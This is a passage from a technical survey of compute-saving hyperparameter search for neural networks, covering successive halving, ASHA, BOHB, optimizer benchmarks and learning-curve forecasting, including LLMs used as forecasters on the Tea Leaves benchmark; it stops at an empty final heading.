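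Some of these promotions are mistakes. If the first four results all come from poor configurations, the best of the four moves up anyway. Li and colleagues estimate roughly √n mistakes among n results at the first stage. That is about 8 mistakes when 16 of 64 configurations should move up, but only about 100 when 2,500 of 10,000 should. A good configuration that isn't promoted at first can still move up later, because the top quarter includes more configurations as results arrive.

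ASHA saves time but doesn't reduce the compute per candidate. With enough machines, it delivers a fully trained configuration in the time of one full run, if runs can resume from checkpoints. For a run to resume exactly, its checkpoint must hold the model's parameters, the optimizer's state, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. Li and colleagues tested ASHA on 500 machines by tuning recurrent language models, an older design.

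### BOHB: adding a statistical model

Successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA normally draw their candidates at random. In *BOHB*, Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018) kept Hyperband's schedule of cuts but replaced most of the random draws with suggestions from a statistical model. They avoided a Gaussian process because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of results, and Hyperband produces many short runs.

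BOHB instead splits the results into a good group and a bad group, and estimates each group's density over the hyperparameter space. It generates candidates in regions where good results are dense and picks the one with the highest ratio of good density to bad density. Maximizing this ratio is equivalent to maximizing expected improvement.

Misleading short runs would distort this model as well as the cuts. BOHB therefore fits the model only to results from the longest training length that has enough of them, which for six hyperparameters means nine results. Its suggestions rest on short runs at first, then on longer runs as these accumulate. BOHB also draws a fixed share of configurations at random. With four brackets and a third of the draws random, it is at most 12 times slower than random search, even if the short runs are useless. Jamieson at first resisted BOHB because of the weaknesses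 of Bayesian optimization, but says in the 2026 talk that it works very well in practice.

### Curves that cross late

All these methods can drop the eventual winner if it is behind at a cut. One common cause is the learning rate. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares the loss surface to a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the valley but also makes it bounce between the walls, which raises the loss. A low rate causes less bouncing but slower progress. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of training (decay), so the bouncing dies down and the loss drops towards the valley floor.

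Suppose that a quarter of the way through training, the model with the high learning rate has a floor of 3.10 and bouncing adds 0.10 to its loss, while the model with the low rate has a floor of 3.15 and bouncing adds 0.02. Successive halving compares the measured losses, 3.20 and 3.17, and keeps the low rate. By the end of training, with the bouncing gone, the high rate might have reached a loss of 2.95 and the low rate 3.05.

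Under cosine decay, a common schedule that ends near zero, the learning rate after a fraction x of the run is about (1 + cos πx)/2 of its peak. That is 99% of the peak after 1/16 of the run and 85% after 1/4. In the 64-run example, all three cuts come before most of the decay, and only one configuration trains through it. Jamieson and Talwalkar's theorem still holds but doesn't help here, because if losses stay far from their final values until the last steps, it requires about 12 times the compute needed to train all 64 configurations to the end.

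The researcher could instead give each short run its own complete decay. But a run whose learning rate has already fallen to near zero doesn't match the start of a longer run, so the survivors have to start again, and the search takes as much compute as 4 full runs instead of 3.25. Branching short decays off a run with a constant learning rate avoids the restarts. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because the best peak learning rate can depend on the length of training.

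How often loss curves cross seems to depend on how the candidates differ. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that loss curves can cross several times during learning-rate decay. In one comparison, changing the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, made the loss fall faster at first and then level off. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints, which would rule out early stopping for such choices.

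Decay did much less harm in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), which studied warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. Decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmup lengths, and where the ranking changed, longer warmups did better. The test used one model size, 100 million parameters, and one random seed.

Crossing also occurs outside pretraining. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studied DPO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The rankings of configurations sometimes fluctuated even after they had become informative, so the study used early scores to decide which runs got more training and set no universal stopping point. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) applied successive halving to reinforcement learning for image generation and robot control. The method used about half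 the compute of trying every candidate but missed the best candidate on one robot task.

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) directly tested the effect of crossing learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, for standard classifiers on tabular data. They found that crossing made it harder to select a classifier with successive halving.

### Later cuts and optimal stopping

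The simplest remedy is to stop runs later and keep more candidates. If all 64 configurations train for 1/16 of a full run, 16 continue to 1/4, and 4 finish, the search uses as much compute as 10 full runs. The savings factor over training all 64 to completion falls from 20 to 6.4.

Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested successive halving on recorded learning curves from models that predict ad clicks, in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*. They cut no candidates in the first 10% of training and varied how many they kept to the end. When they kept 32 of 256, the best candidate was among them in all 100 trials for each type of model. At equal compute, keeping more candidates to the end helped more than forecasting the curves, because the forecasting model needed complete runs to learn from.

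A different remedy is to stop insisting on the best of a fixed list. In *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization*, Streeter (2019) assumes an unlimited supply of random configurations, a target that any of them might reach, and knowledge of how learning curves usually behave. If a stopping rule lets a new run reach the target with probability q at an average cost of c, the expected total cost K satisfies

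K = c + (1 − q)K, so K = c/q

Streeter proves that the best policy is to apply the rule with the highest q/c to one new configuration after another and never resume a stopped run.

When 5% of full runs reach the target, random search needs 20 full runs on average to find one that does. Suppose a rule stops every run at 1/16 of its length and continues only the best quarter, losing a fifth of the successes. The chance that a started run succeeds is then q = 0.04, and each started run uses c ≈ 0.30 of a full run on average, so the expected compute per success is c/q ≈ 7.4 full runs. A harsher rule that continues only the best tenth and loses half the successes has q = 0.025 and c ≈ 0.16, which lowers the expected compute to 6.25 full runs. Losing configurations whose learning curves overtake the others late is therefore acceptable if enough other good configurations already rank near the top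 at the early check.

Streeter's rules were up to 13 times as fast as random search when they had recorded curves from the same task in advance, but most of that gain disappeared when the program had to learn the curves during the search. Hyperband was slower than random search on one of the two tasks.

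## Head-to-head benchmarks of hyperparameter optimizers

Comparing two search methods takes far more compute than using one. A method with a savings factor of s over random search beats it in a single contest at equal budgets with probability s/(s + 1), which is two-thirds when s is 2. To have an even chance of detecting that advantage at the 95% confidence level, a researcher needs about 35 contests. With 50 full runs per search, the two methods need 3,500 runs in total, which would cost about $1.3 million for the billion-parameter model above.

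### Replaying stored runs

Benchmark designers train a set of configurations once and store the learning curves. In a tabular benchmark, the search method picks configurations from this set, and the program looks up each result and adds the compute used by the original run to the search's total. *FIRE* (2026) describes LCBench, a widely used example with 2,000 curves per data set. Each curve covers 51 epochs, or passes through the training data, for a network with seven hyperparameters.

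A surrogate benchmark uses a statistical model fitted to stored runs to predict the result for any configuration in the search range, including ones that were never run. YAHPO Gym is a suite of such models, and several recent large comparisons use it, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization via Budget Allocation in Lipschitz Spaces* (2025).

Replaying searches on recorded results takes almost no compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used about 11,800 GPU-hours to train and evaluate its models, and then simulated 15,000 searches. Actually running those searches would have taken the compute of about 135,000 full runs.

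In a stored benchmark, someone has already chosen the hyperparameters and sensible ranges for them, which a researcher would normally have to work out. The models are also usually small enough to train thousands of times. Where each configuration has only one stored run, as in the DPO benchmark, a search that repeats a configuration gets the same result instead of a new noisy one. The search may also win by finding a configuration whose single run was lucky.

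Surrogates add their own errors. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026) compared its surrogate's predictions with stored results withheld from the surrogate. The typical error was below 10% of the range of scores in most settings, and mostly between 10% and 20% in the rest. That is accurate enough to tell good regions from bad ones, but the difference between two good optimizers can easily be smaller than this error.

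### Hyperband, BOHB and the double-budget test

The best-known claim that early stopping saves compute comes from the 2018 Hyperband paper. Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a small convolutional network on three image datasets. They gave each method the compute of 50 full training runs and repeated every search ten times. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. The best competitor, a form of Bayesian optimization called SMAC with an added early-stopping rule, was at most 7 times as fast as random search.

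Hyperband's design limits its speedup over random search. When runs range from 1/256 of full length to full length, the bracket that cuts configurations earliest tests 256 of them with the compute of about five full runs, roughly 50 times as many as random search could test. Li and colleagues measured a 70-fold speedup in one experiment, but training time in that experiment grew with the square of the amount of data, so tests on small samples took disproportionately little time.

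They also compared every method with random search on twice the budget. A researcher can double the budget by renting a second machine, without new software or waiting for earlier results. A method with savings factor s beats this baseline with probability s/(s + 2), so s must be above 2 for the method to win more than half the time. On the three image sets, only Hyperband and SMAC with early stopping consistently beat this baseline, while the three standard Bayesian methods did not.

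In a second experiment, with 117 mostly small data sets and 110 hyperparameters, double-budget random search had the best average rank, but nearly all test errors were within half a percentage point of ordinary random search's. The setup put Hyperband at a disadvantage because many of the models trained in seconds, so stopping early saved little time. On the 21 data sets where smaller samples shortened training substantially, Hyperband performed very slightly better than double-budget random search.

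Architecture search, which looks for good network designs automatically, had a similar problem with weak baselines. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading specialized method, on two standard tasks. A random search whose candidates shared trained parameters did even better.

Falkner and colleagues reported an even larger factor for BOHB, which adds a statistical model to Hyperband. They tuned six hyperparameters of small networks on surrogate benchmarks built from six data sets. Hyperband was at first about three times as fast as random search, but its advantage shrank over time. BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times as fast. That figure comes from the end of a long search, when Hyperband was still drawing configurations at random and had almost stopped improving. Researchers with enough compute for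 only a few full runs would stop long before that point.

The test of BOHB on real training runs was more modest. BOHB tuned an image classifier to 2.78% error in 33 GPU-days. Two architecture searches had reached 2.4% and 2.1%, but they used 60 and 95 times the compute and larger networks, so the comparison is rough.

### The 2020 black-box challenge

Despite such results, few researchers used these methods. In a survey of papers from two major conferences in 2019 and 2020, only 6% to 7% had tuned hyperparameters with anything other than manual, grid or random search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2020 whose organizers hoped to change that.

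Each entry had to tune standard machine-learning models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on 60 hidden problems. It could test 128 configurations per problem, in 16 batches of eight, and couldn't stop runs early. The score ran from 0, the average result of a single random configuration, to 100, the best result known. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a statistical model to choose configurations. The organizers also ran several packages with their default settings:

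| Entry | Score | Tests random search needs for that score | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |
| OpenTuner | 76.9 | 156 | 1.2 |
| pycma | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| hyperopt | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Scikit-Optimize | 88.1 | 2,114 | 16.5 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| NVIDIA (second place) | 92.9 | 12,089 | 94 |
| Huawei (first place) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |

OpenTuner and pycma, which both use evolutionary search, would fail the double-budget test. TuRBO and Scikit-Optimize both use Bayesian optimization, and TuRBO restricts it to a region around the best results so far. NVIDIA's team took half of each batch from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, which raised the savings factor to more than four times that of either package alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that each package made progress on problems where the other got stuck.

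### Large savings, small gains

A 121-fold saving can come with only a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a random configuration averages 80% accuracy on some problem and the best known one reaches 90%. A score of 75.8 then corresponds to 87.6% accuracy and a score of 93.5 to 89.4%, so the winner would gain 1.8 percentage points.

Random search improves slowly once it has found a decent configuration. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance r from it. With d hyperparameters that matter, the chance that a random draw lands within r is proportional to rᵈ, so the best of n draws lies at a distance of about n^(−1/d). Its excess loss, meaning how far it is above the lowest loss possible, shrinks like

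n^(−2/d)

With eight hyperparameters, 100 times as many draws reduce the excess loss by a factor of only 3.2. In the challenge, 121 times as many draws reduced the gap to a perfect score by a factor of 3.7, from 24.2 to 6.5.

*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) supports the assumption of a quadratic shape. It trained 1,024 random configurations of each of three models, including a 33-million-parameter language model. Near the optimum, the spread of scores matched what a quadratic surface with added noise would produce.

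The savings factor can grow without limit even as the possible improvement in loss shrinks toward zero. If random search ends at a loss of 3.02 and the best possible loss is 3.00, no search method can improve on it by more than 0.02. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, that improvement is equivalent to using about 14% more compute in the final run, even if random search would need 100 times as many experiments to find it.

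### Stopping everything after one epoch

Later work questioned how much of the savings from early stopping depends on a clever schedule. Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023), in *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, trained 200 random configurations for one epoch each, then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs, one-fortieth of the 20,000 needed to train every configuration fully, and the final error was similar. Successive halving used about four times as many epochs as this simple rule to reach a similar result. The pattern held on four popular benchmarks because good and bad configurations were already easy to tell apart after the first epoch.

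Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) followed up in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* with tests on real learning curves from 17 data sets, partly because surrogates make curves unrealistically smooth. They varied how early each method stopped its runs and compared the resulting trade-offs between compute and error. Stopping every run after the same number of epochs gave the best range of trade-offs on nearly every data set, ahead of successive halving and two methods that extrapolate learning curves.

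On these benchmarks, most of the saving over full-length random search comes from simply stopping runs early, so a multi-fidelity method should have to beat random search with a fixed early stop. But the 2024 study covers only fully connected networks, and Egelé and colleagues had already asked for harder benchmarks in 2023. Stopping after one epoch also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they see most of their pretraining text only once and one epoch is the whole run. The nearest equivalent would be to stop after 1% of training, when the learning rate may still be warming up.

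### Benchmarks on language models

Savings are much smaller in the few benchmarks that use language-model training. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) built a simulator from 472 pretraining runs of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a different mixture of five text sources. Its method uses a Gaussian process to choose the mixture, model size and training length for each experiment. The method was 3.3 times as fast as random search and 2.6 times as fast as multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization at a fixed model size. But the original runs lasted only 196 steps, so the simulator contains no information about mixtures that become better later in training.

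The 2026 DPO benchmark covers a later stage of training, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It compares four adaptive methods with random search on two hyperparameters, and reports the gain in chat quality at equal compute instead of a savings factor. Quality is the average of several test scores, each in units of its standard deviation across configurations. The benchmark uses a surrogate model to estimate quality between stored runs. With a Gaussian-process surrogate and the compute of about 16 full runs, the adaptive methods gained between 0.05 and 0.10 units over random search, and BOHB gained the most. CQR, which predicts a range of outcomes for each configuration, was best with three other surrogates fitted to the same runs, so the ranking depends partly on the surrogate. Only CQR had a detectable gain under all four surrogates.

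The benchmark also shows that validation loss, the usual target of these searches, was a poor guide to chat quality. On a scale from 0 for the best configuration for chat quality to 1 for the worst, the configuration with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62. A search method that finds this configuration quickly would save compute but optimize for the wrong measure.

Some newer tests include language models as optimizers. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) evaluates LLM agents in this role. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), an LLM tuner reached a slightly lower loss in 10 trials than hyperopt's method, TPE, did in 30.

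### AlgoPerf: training algorithms with the tuning included

Better update rules can also save compute, and the AlgoPerf competition compares them without letting uneven tuning distort the results. Entrants submit complete training algorithms, and the organizers measure how long each one takes to reach fixed validation targets on the same hardware.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analyzed the first round of the AlgoPerf competition, which had 18 submissions and eight main tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. Under one set of rules, each algorithm came with ranges for its hyperparameters. For each task, the organizers drew five configurations from those ranges, took the time of the fastest, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. Under the other set of rules, each algorithm had to work without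 any outside tuning.

Distributed Shampoo, which adjusts groups of parameters jointly instead of one by one, won the comparison with tuning. It took 28% less time than a carefully tuned baseline, making it about 1.4x faster. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, won the comparison without tuning and took 8% less time than its baseline (about 1.09x faster).

Schedule-Free AdamW also took about 10% less time than the tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed. The tuned baseline used five machines at once, and the score counts only the fastest. If all five ran until the fastest reached its target, the baseline would have used about 5.6 times as much compute as Schedule-Free AdamW, more because of the tuning than because of slower training.

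*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with 13 entries, no outside tuning and an added language-model task. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up was nominally a newer algorithm, AdEMAMix, but it was in effect well-tuned AdamW, the standard algorithm, because its new component was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and none of the tasks ran for much more than 113,000. A version with the new component working came twelfth.

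The ranking also depended on how difficult the targets were. Muon, a newer algorithm popular for language models, came sixth but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier.

### What moves the savings factor

The strength of the baseline can change the savings factor severalfold. Turner and colleagues let random search sample on a logarithmic scale where that made sense. In the earlier example of learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, if the good values lie below 0.01, a new method compared with uniform random search would show a savings factor of almost 7 just from sampling on a logarithmic scale.

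An optimizer's advantage depends on the number of hyperparameters but doesn't always grow with it. In an experiment with only three hyperparameters, Hyperband was just 6 times as fast as random search, because random draws already cover a small space well. On an artificial function with 64 hyperparameters, BOHB fell behind simpler model-based methods because its low-compute tests had become too noisy to help.

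An optimizer needs enough budget to learn from its early results. On the DPO benchmark, when the budget was the compute of two full runs, no method was detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the method could use any results to choose what to try next.

Hyperparameter search saves less compute when good defaults are available. In the 2026 AlgoPerf study, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. About 70% of the configurations of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, performed very badly on average, so a search that starts from random draws has a lot of room to improve. But tuning NAdamW separately for each task made it only about 1.5 times as fast as the best single configuration for all nine tasks, and tuning Muon this way made it 2.1 times as fast. Settings that worked on earlier problems can also serve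 as defaults. When the organizers of the 2020 challenge revealed the names of the hyperparameters, several teams improved greatly by starting from such settings.

Finally, chance can decide a comparison that uses few repeats. In the first AlgoPerf round, the tuned baseline and two other entries reached the target for one image classifier with some random seeds and narrowly missed it with others, so a test with a single seed could have passed or failed any of them. In the 2020 challenge, even 100 repeats on each of the 60 problems left a 10% chance that the order of the top five was wrong.

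## Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Successive halving ranks unfinished runs by their current losses, so when learning curves cross, it can drop the run that would have finished best. Learning-curve extrapolation instead ranks runs by their predicted final losses. A formula or model predicts the rest of each curve from its first part, and sometimes from the run's configuration too. Even an accurate forecast saves compute only if it leads to a better choice of runs than current losses do.

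### Fitting a formula

A common choice is a power law that levels off:

L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−γ)

D is the number of tokens so far, and L₀ is the loss the run would approach if it went on forever. A sets the size of the loss above L₀, and γ sets how fast that excess shrinks as D grows. Each doubling of D multiplies the excess by 2^(−γ), so each doubling lowers the loss by 2^(−γ) times as much as the previous one did.

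Suppose the billion-parameter model will train on 32 billion tokens, and its loss is 3.40 after 2 billion, 3.20 after 4 billion and 3.05 after 8 billion. The loss drops by 0.20 and then 0.15, so each drop is 0.75 times the one before, and γ = log₂(0.20/0.15) ≈ 0.415. The next two doublings should lower the loss by 0.113 and 0.084, to about 2.85 at the end of the run. If training continued forever, the remaining drops after 8 billion tokens would add up to 0.15 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 0.45, so L₀ is 3.05 − 0.45 = 2.60. A is then about 1.07, with D in billions.

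This forecast needs only a quarter of the run, but it magnifies noise. If the third loss is measured as 3.06 instead of 3.05, the factor falls to 0.70 and the forecast rises by 0.04 to 2.89. Some of the noise averages out when the curve is fitted to many points instead of three.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used this formula on runs with a constant learning rate after a short warmup. For a model with 4 billion parameters, they fitted it to the first 120 billion tokens and predicted a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion. The actual loss was 2.070.

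They also report a failure. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model at four learning rates, fitted the formula to the losses from the first 120 billion tokens and compared the forecasts with the actual losses at 200 billion. Three forecasts were close, but the one for the lowest learning rate, 0.00008, was clearly worse. At that rate the model learned so slowly that its loss curve had not begun to flatten, and the fitted curve kept falling steeply.

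If the two drops in the example are 0.20 and 0.19, the factor is 0.95, and the formula puts L₀ at 3.6 below the last measurement, which would be an impossible negative loss. A curve that has barely started to flatten gives very little information about where it will level off. The error also makes a bad configuration look good, so a search that keeps the lowest forecasts will tend to select it.

### Adding uncertainty and the learning-rate schedule

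No one formula fits every curve, and a single predicted value doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In 2015, Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter combined 11 formulas and sampled many plausible fits to estimate the probability that a run would beat the best result so far. They stopped runs when that probability was low, which made their searches roughly twice as fast.

Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization, from 2014, fits one Gaussian process to all the learning curves in a search, so a finished run improves the forecasts for unfinished runs with similar configurations. The method can pause a run and resume it later if its forecast improves.

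Sampling plausible fits for every curve is slow. LC-PFN, which Steven Adriaensen and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves nearly all of that work to a single training phase. It is a prior-fitted network, a neural network trained on artificial data generated from assumptions about real data. It was trained on millions of artificial learning curves to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given the start of a real curve, it produces a range of likely continuations in one step. The artificial curves level off as typical training curves do, and they contain nothing specific to language models.

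None of these methods takes account of a planned drop in the learning rate. Schedule-aware laws add it to the formula. In the version that Howe Tissue and colleagues published in 2024, the loss is

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and S₂ grows as the learning rate falls. The last term is the extra drop in loss from learning rate decay. A researcher who has estimated C from earlier runs can forecast this drop before it starts.

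### Curves that coincide across model sizes

Another approach uses a small model's complete loss curve as the template for a large model's. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each run's training loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters nearly coincided, although the largest run took 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Bergsma and colleagues call this collapse. Shikai Qiu and colleagues had found it earlier in small models trained without weight decay.

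Collapse requires three things to match across model sizes. One is the learning-rate schedule, and another is the number of training tokens per parameter. The third is a timescale that comes from weight decay. In AdamW, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate η times the weight decay λ, so the effect of an old update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. As a share of a run of T steps, this is

τ = 1/(ηλT)

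With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, updates fade over 10,000 steps, and in a run of 50,000 steps τ is 0.2.

The explanation for collapse starts from runs with a constant learning rate, where every point on the loss curve is also the end of a shorter run. One scaling law therefore describes both the curve and the final losses. Dividing the curve by its final loss cancels the dependence on model size, so the result depends only on the fraction of training completed and the tokens per parameter. The timescale τ affects how much noise from individual updates remains in the parameters, and the learning rate schedule determines when that noise shrinks. Bergsma and colleagues derived the effect of τ from a simplified quadratic model of the loss. The published Llama 2 loss curves don't coincide, because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in τ.

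To tune a large model, the researcher trains a small one for each combination of schedule, τ and tokens per parameter in the sweep. The researcher then trains each large configuration for part of its full length and finds the final loss that best aligns its curve with the matching small model's. Suppose that after 30% of training, configuration A has a loss of 2.86 and B has 2.88. If the small model with A's settings had a loss 1.10 times its final value at that point, and the one with B's settings had a loss 1.12 times its final value, the forecasts are 2.86/1.10 = 2.60 for A and 2.88/1.12 = 2.57 for B, so B should finish with the lower loss even though it is currently behind.

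Bergsma and colleagues tested this on two sweeps of weight decay, using a formula fitted to 111-million-parameter runs in place of separate small runs. The forecasts identified a setting practically as good as the best after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. If each sweep had eight settings and only the chosen run continued to the end, the sweeps would use as much compute as 3.1 and 1.7 full runs instead of 8, reducing compute by factors of 2.6 and 4.7. Picking the setting that was best so far failed on the smaller model but worked early in training on the larger one, so only the smaller model's sweep shows a benefit from forecasting over simply stopping early.

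The same work suggests that holding τ constant across runs can prevent some crossings. Researchers who compare batch sizes usually keep the weight decay fixed, which changes τ from run to run and makes the curves cross. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in order, and the best batch size was clear after about 25% of training.

### The Tea Leaves benchmark

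*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of forecasting. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that 184 authors shared on the Hugging Face Hub. The forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts its loss or reward at eight later points, including the end of the run. LLMs also receive the configuration, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code.

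The skill score compares each forecast with a simple baseline that repeats the last observed value. For every run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's average error by the baseline's. They take the geometric mean of these ratios within each group of runs and then across groups, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On one small pretraining run, Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.045 on average and the baseline by 1.24, which gives a ratio of 0.036 and a skill of 0.96. Because the mean is geometric, halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another.

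| Forecaster | Skill on pretraining and fine-tuning losses | Skill on reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Power-law fit | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Chronos-2, a general time-series model | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Last value | 0 | 0 |

On loss curves, the LLMs' lead over LC-PFN is too small to be certain. On the runs that both forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.08. Claude Opus 5 did better when it saw only the curve, with a skill of 0.71, the only off-the-shelf LLM result clearly ahead of LC-PFN. The extra information helped most where the early curve was misleading. On pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the observed part, the extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

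The strongest LLMs also need less of the curve. On a subset of 100 runs, their skill after 10% of training was 0.51 to 0.54, compared with 0.18 for LC-PFN.

Every method did worse on the runs from the Hub. Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.31, GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.30 and LC-PFN to 0.07. Much of the problem is sparse logging. Each 2% of a typical Hub run contained 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the other runs. Even a curve chosen with hindsight fit the Hub runs less closely than the others. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-logged curves to the same density as the Hub runs and added similar noise, which accounted for 95% of that difference.

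Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs and added to the prompt the complete curves of the three with the most similar configurations, excluding runs from the same family of sweeps. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. With a database of 17 runs, the nearest match was usually less similar, so the error fell by only 10%, which could be chance. The benefit doesn't depend on an LLM. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that also takes hyperparameters as input, reached a skill of 0.82 with the same three curves, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But for 11% to 16% of the runs, adding related curves more than doubled the error.

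Running the LLMs as agents that could execute code and search the literature helped much less. It cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single call and changed skill by at most 0.11. Training a small model was a better use of resources. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 918 logged runs in about 1.2 GPU-hours matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves, but on reinforcement learning runs it did worse than using the last observed value as the prediction.

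### Rewards are harder to forecast

In reinforcement learning the curve usually shows a reward, such as the share of math problems solved, which rises towards a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the reward rises. Early in the run, when the compute used so far (C) is far below C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B. A run with a low ceiling and an early midpoint can therefore look the same at this stage as one with a high ceiling and a late midpoint.

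Two hypothetical training recipes both start at 30% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. After 100 GPU-hours they are at 32.7% and 32.9%, a difference that noise would easily hide. After 10,000 GPU-hours they are at 57% and 80%.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test which design choices raise the performance ceiling and which only affect how fast a run approaches it. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and successfully predicted the performance of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They used the fitted curves to choose between design options, but calculating how much compute this saved would require comparing it with choosing between the same options based on current rewards.

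*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also reports very regular curves. They trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong. On a log-log plot, this error fell in a straight line as compute increased. This relationship fitted the data with R² above 0.99, and lines fitted to the early steps closely predicted the rest of the run. Tan and colleagues didn't use the forecasts to stop any runs, so this is evidence only that the forecasts were accurate.

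The low scores on Tea Leaves don't necessarily contradict these results. Tan and colleagues repeated every configuration three times and measured performance on a fixed test set. Most of the reinforcement-learning curves in Tea Leaves are rewards logged during single training runs, where the noise can be as large as the trend. Seeing more of the run also helps. After 20% of training, LC-PFN's error was 0.83 times the error from using the last observed value as the prediction. After 50%, the ratio fell to 0.59. Leaving out the very start of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues recommend, lowered the same ratio from 1.37 to 0.80 for a combination of simple formulas.

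A research agent's best score so far traces a similar curve, which stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. Zhao and colleagues found that, for a single agent's run, no forecaster could beat predicting that the score would stay at its last value. Pooling the early parts of all runs on the same task worked better. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of how much each of 100 tasks would still improve had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. Such forecasts could help a researcher decide which task deserves more agent runs.

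### Runs that are about to fail

Stopping a run that is going to collapse would save compute whether or not the run belongs to a sweep. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 runs that failed, for example through an unrecovered jump in the loss, with 200 healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the run away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one in 73% of comparisons. When it was 10% away, they did so in between 61% and 67%. LC-PFN did no better than chance.

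In a more realistic test, each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise a false alarm on one in five healthy runs. The best monitor, a set of decision trees based on curve statistics, caught 41% of the failures. One simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same measure that had defined 38 of the failures. The decision trees saved an average of 20% of the budget per failing run, but false alarms wasted 17% per healthy run. With 100 failing runs and 200 healthy ones, stopping every flagged run would have saved the compute of 20 full runs and wasted that of 34.

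Problems in a run can be easier to spot by comparing its loss curve with a smaller model's. Bergsma and colleagues noticed a rise in the loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model only after 90% of training. Comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the rise had started at around 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware resources. They traced it to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, fixed it and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. This is a single case, but small, gradual drifts like this one are hard to see without a reference curve.

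### From forecasts to savings

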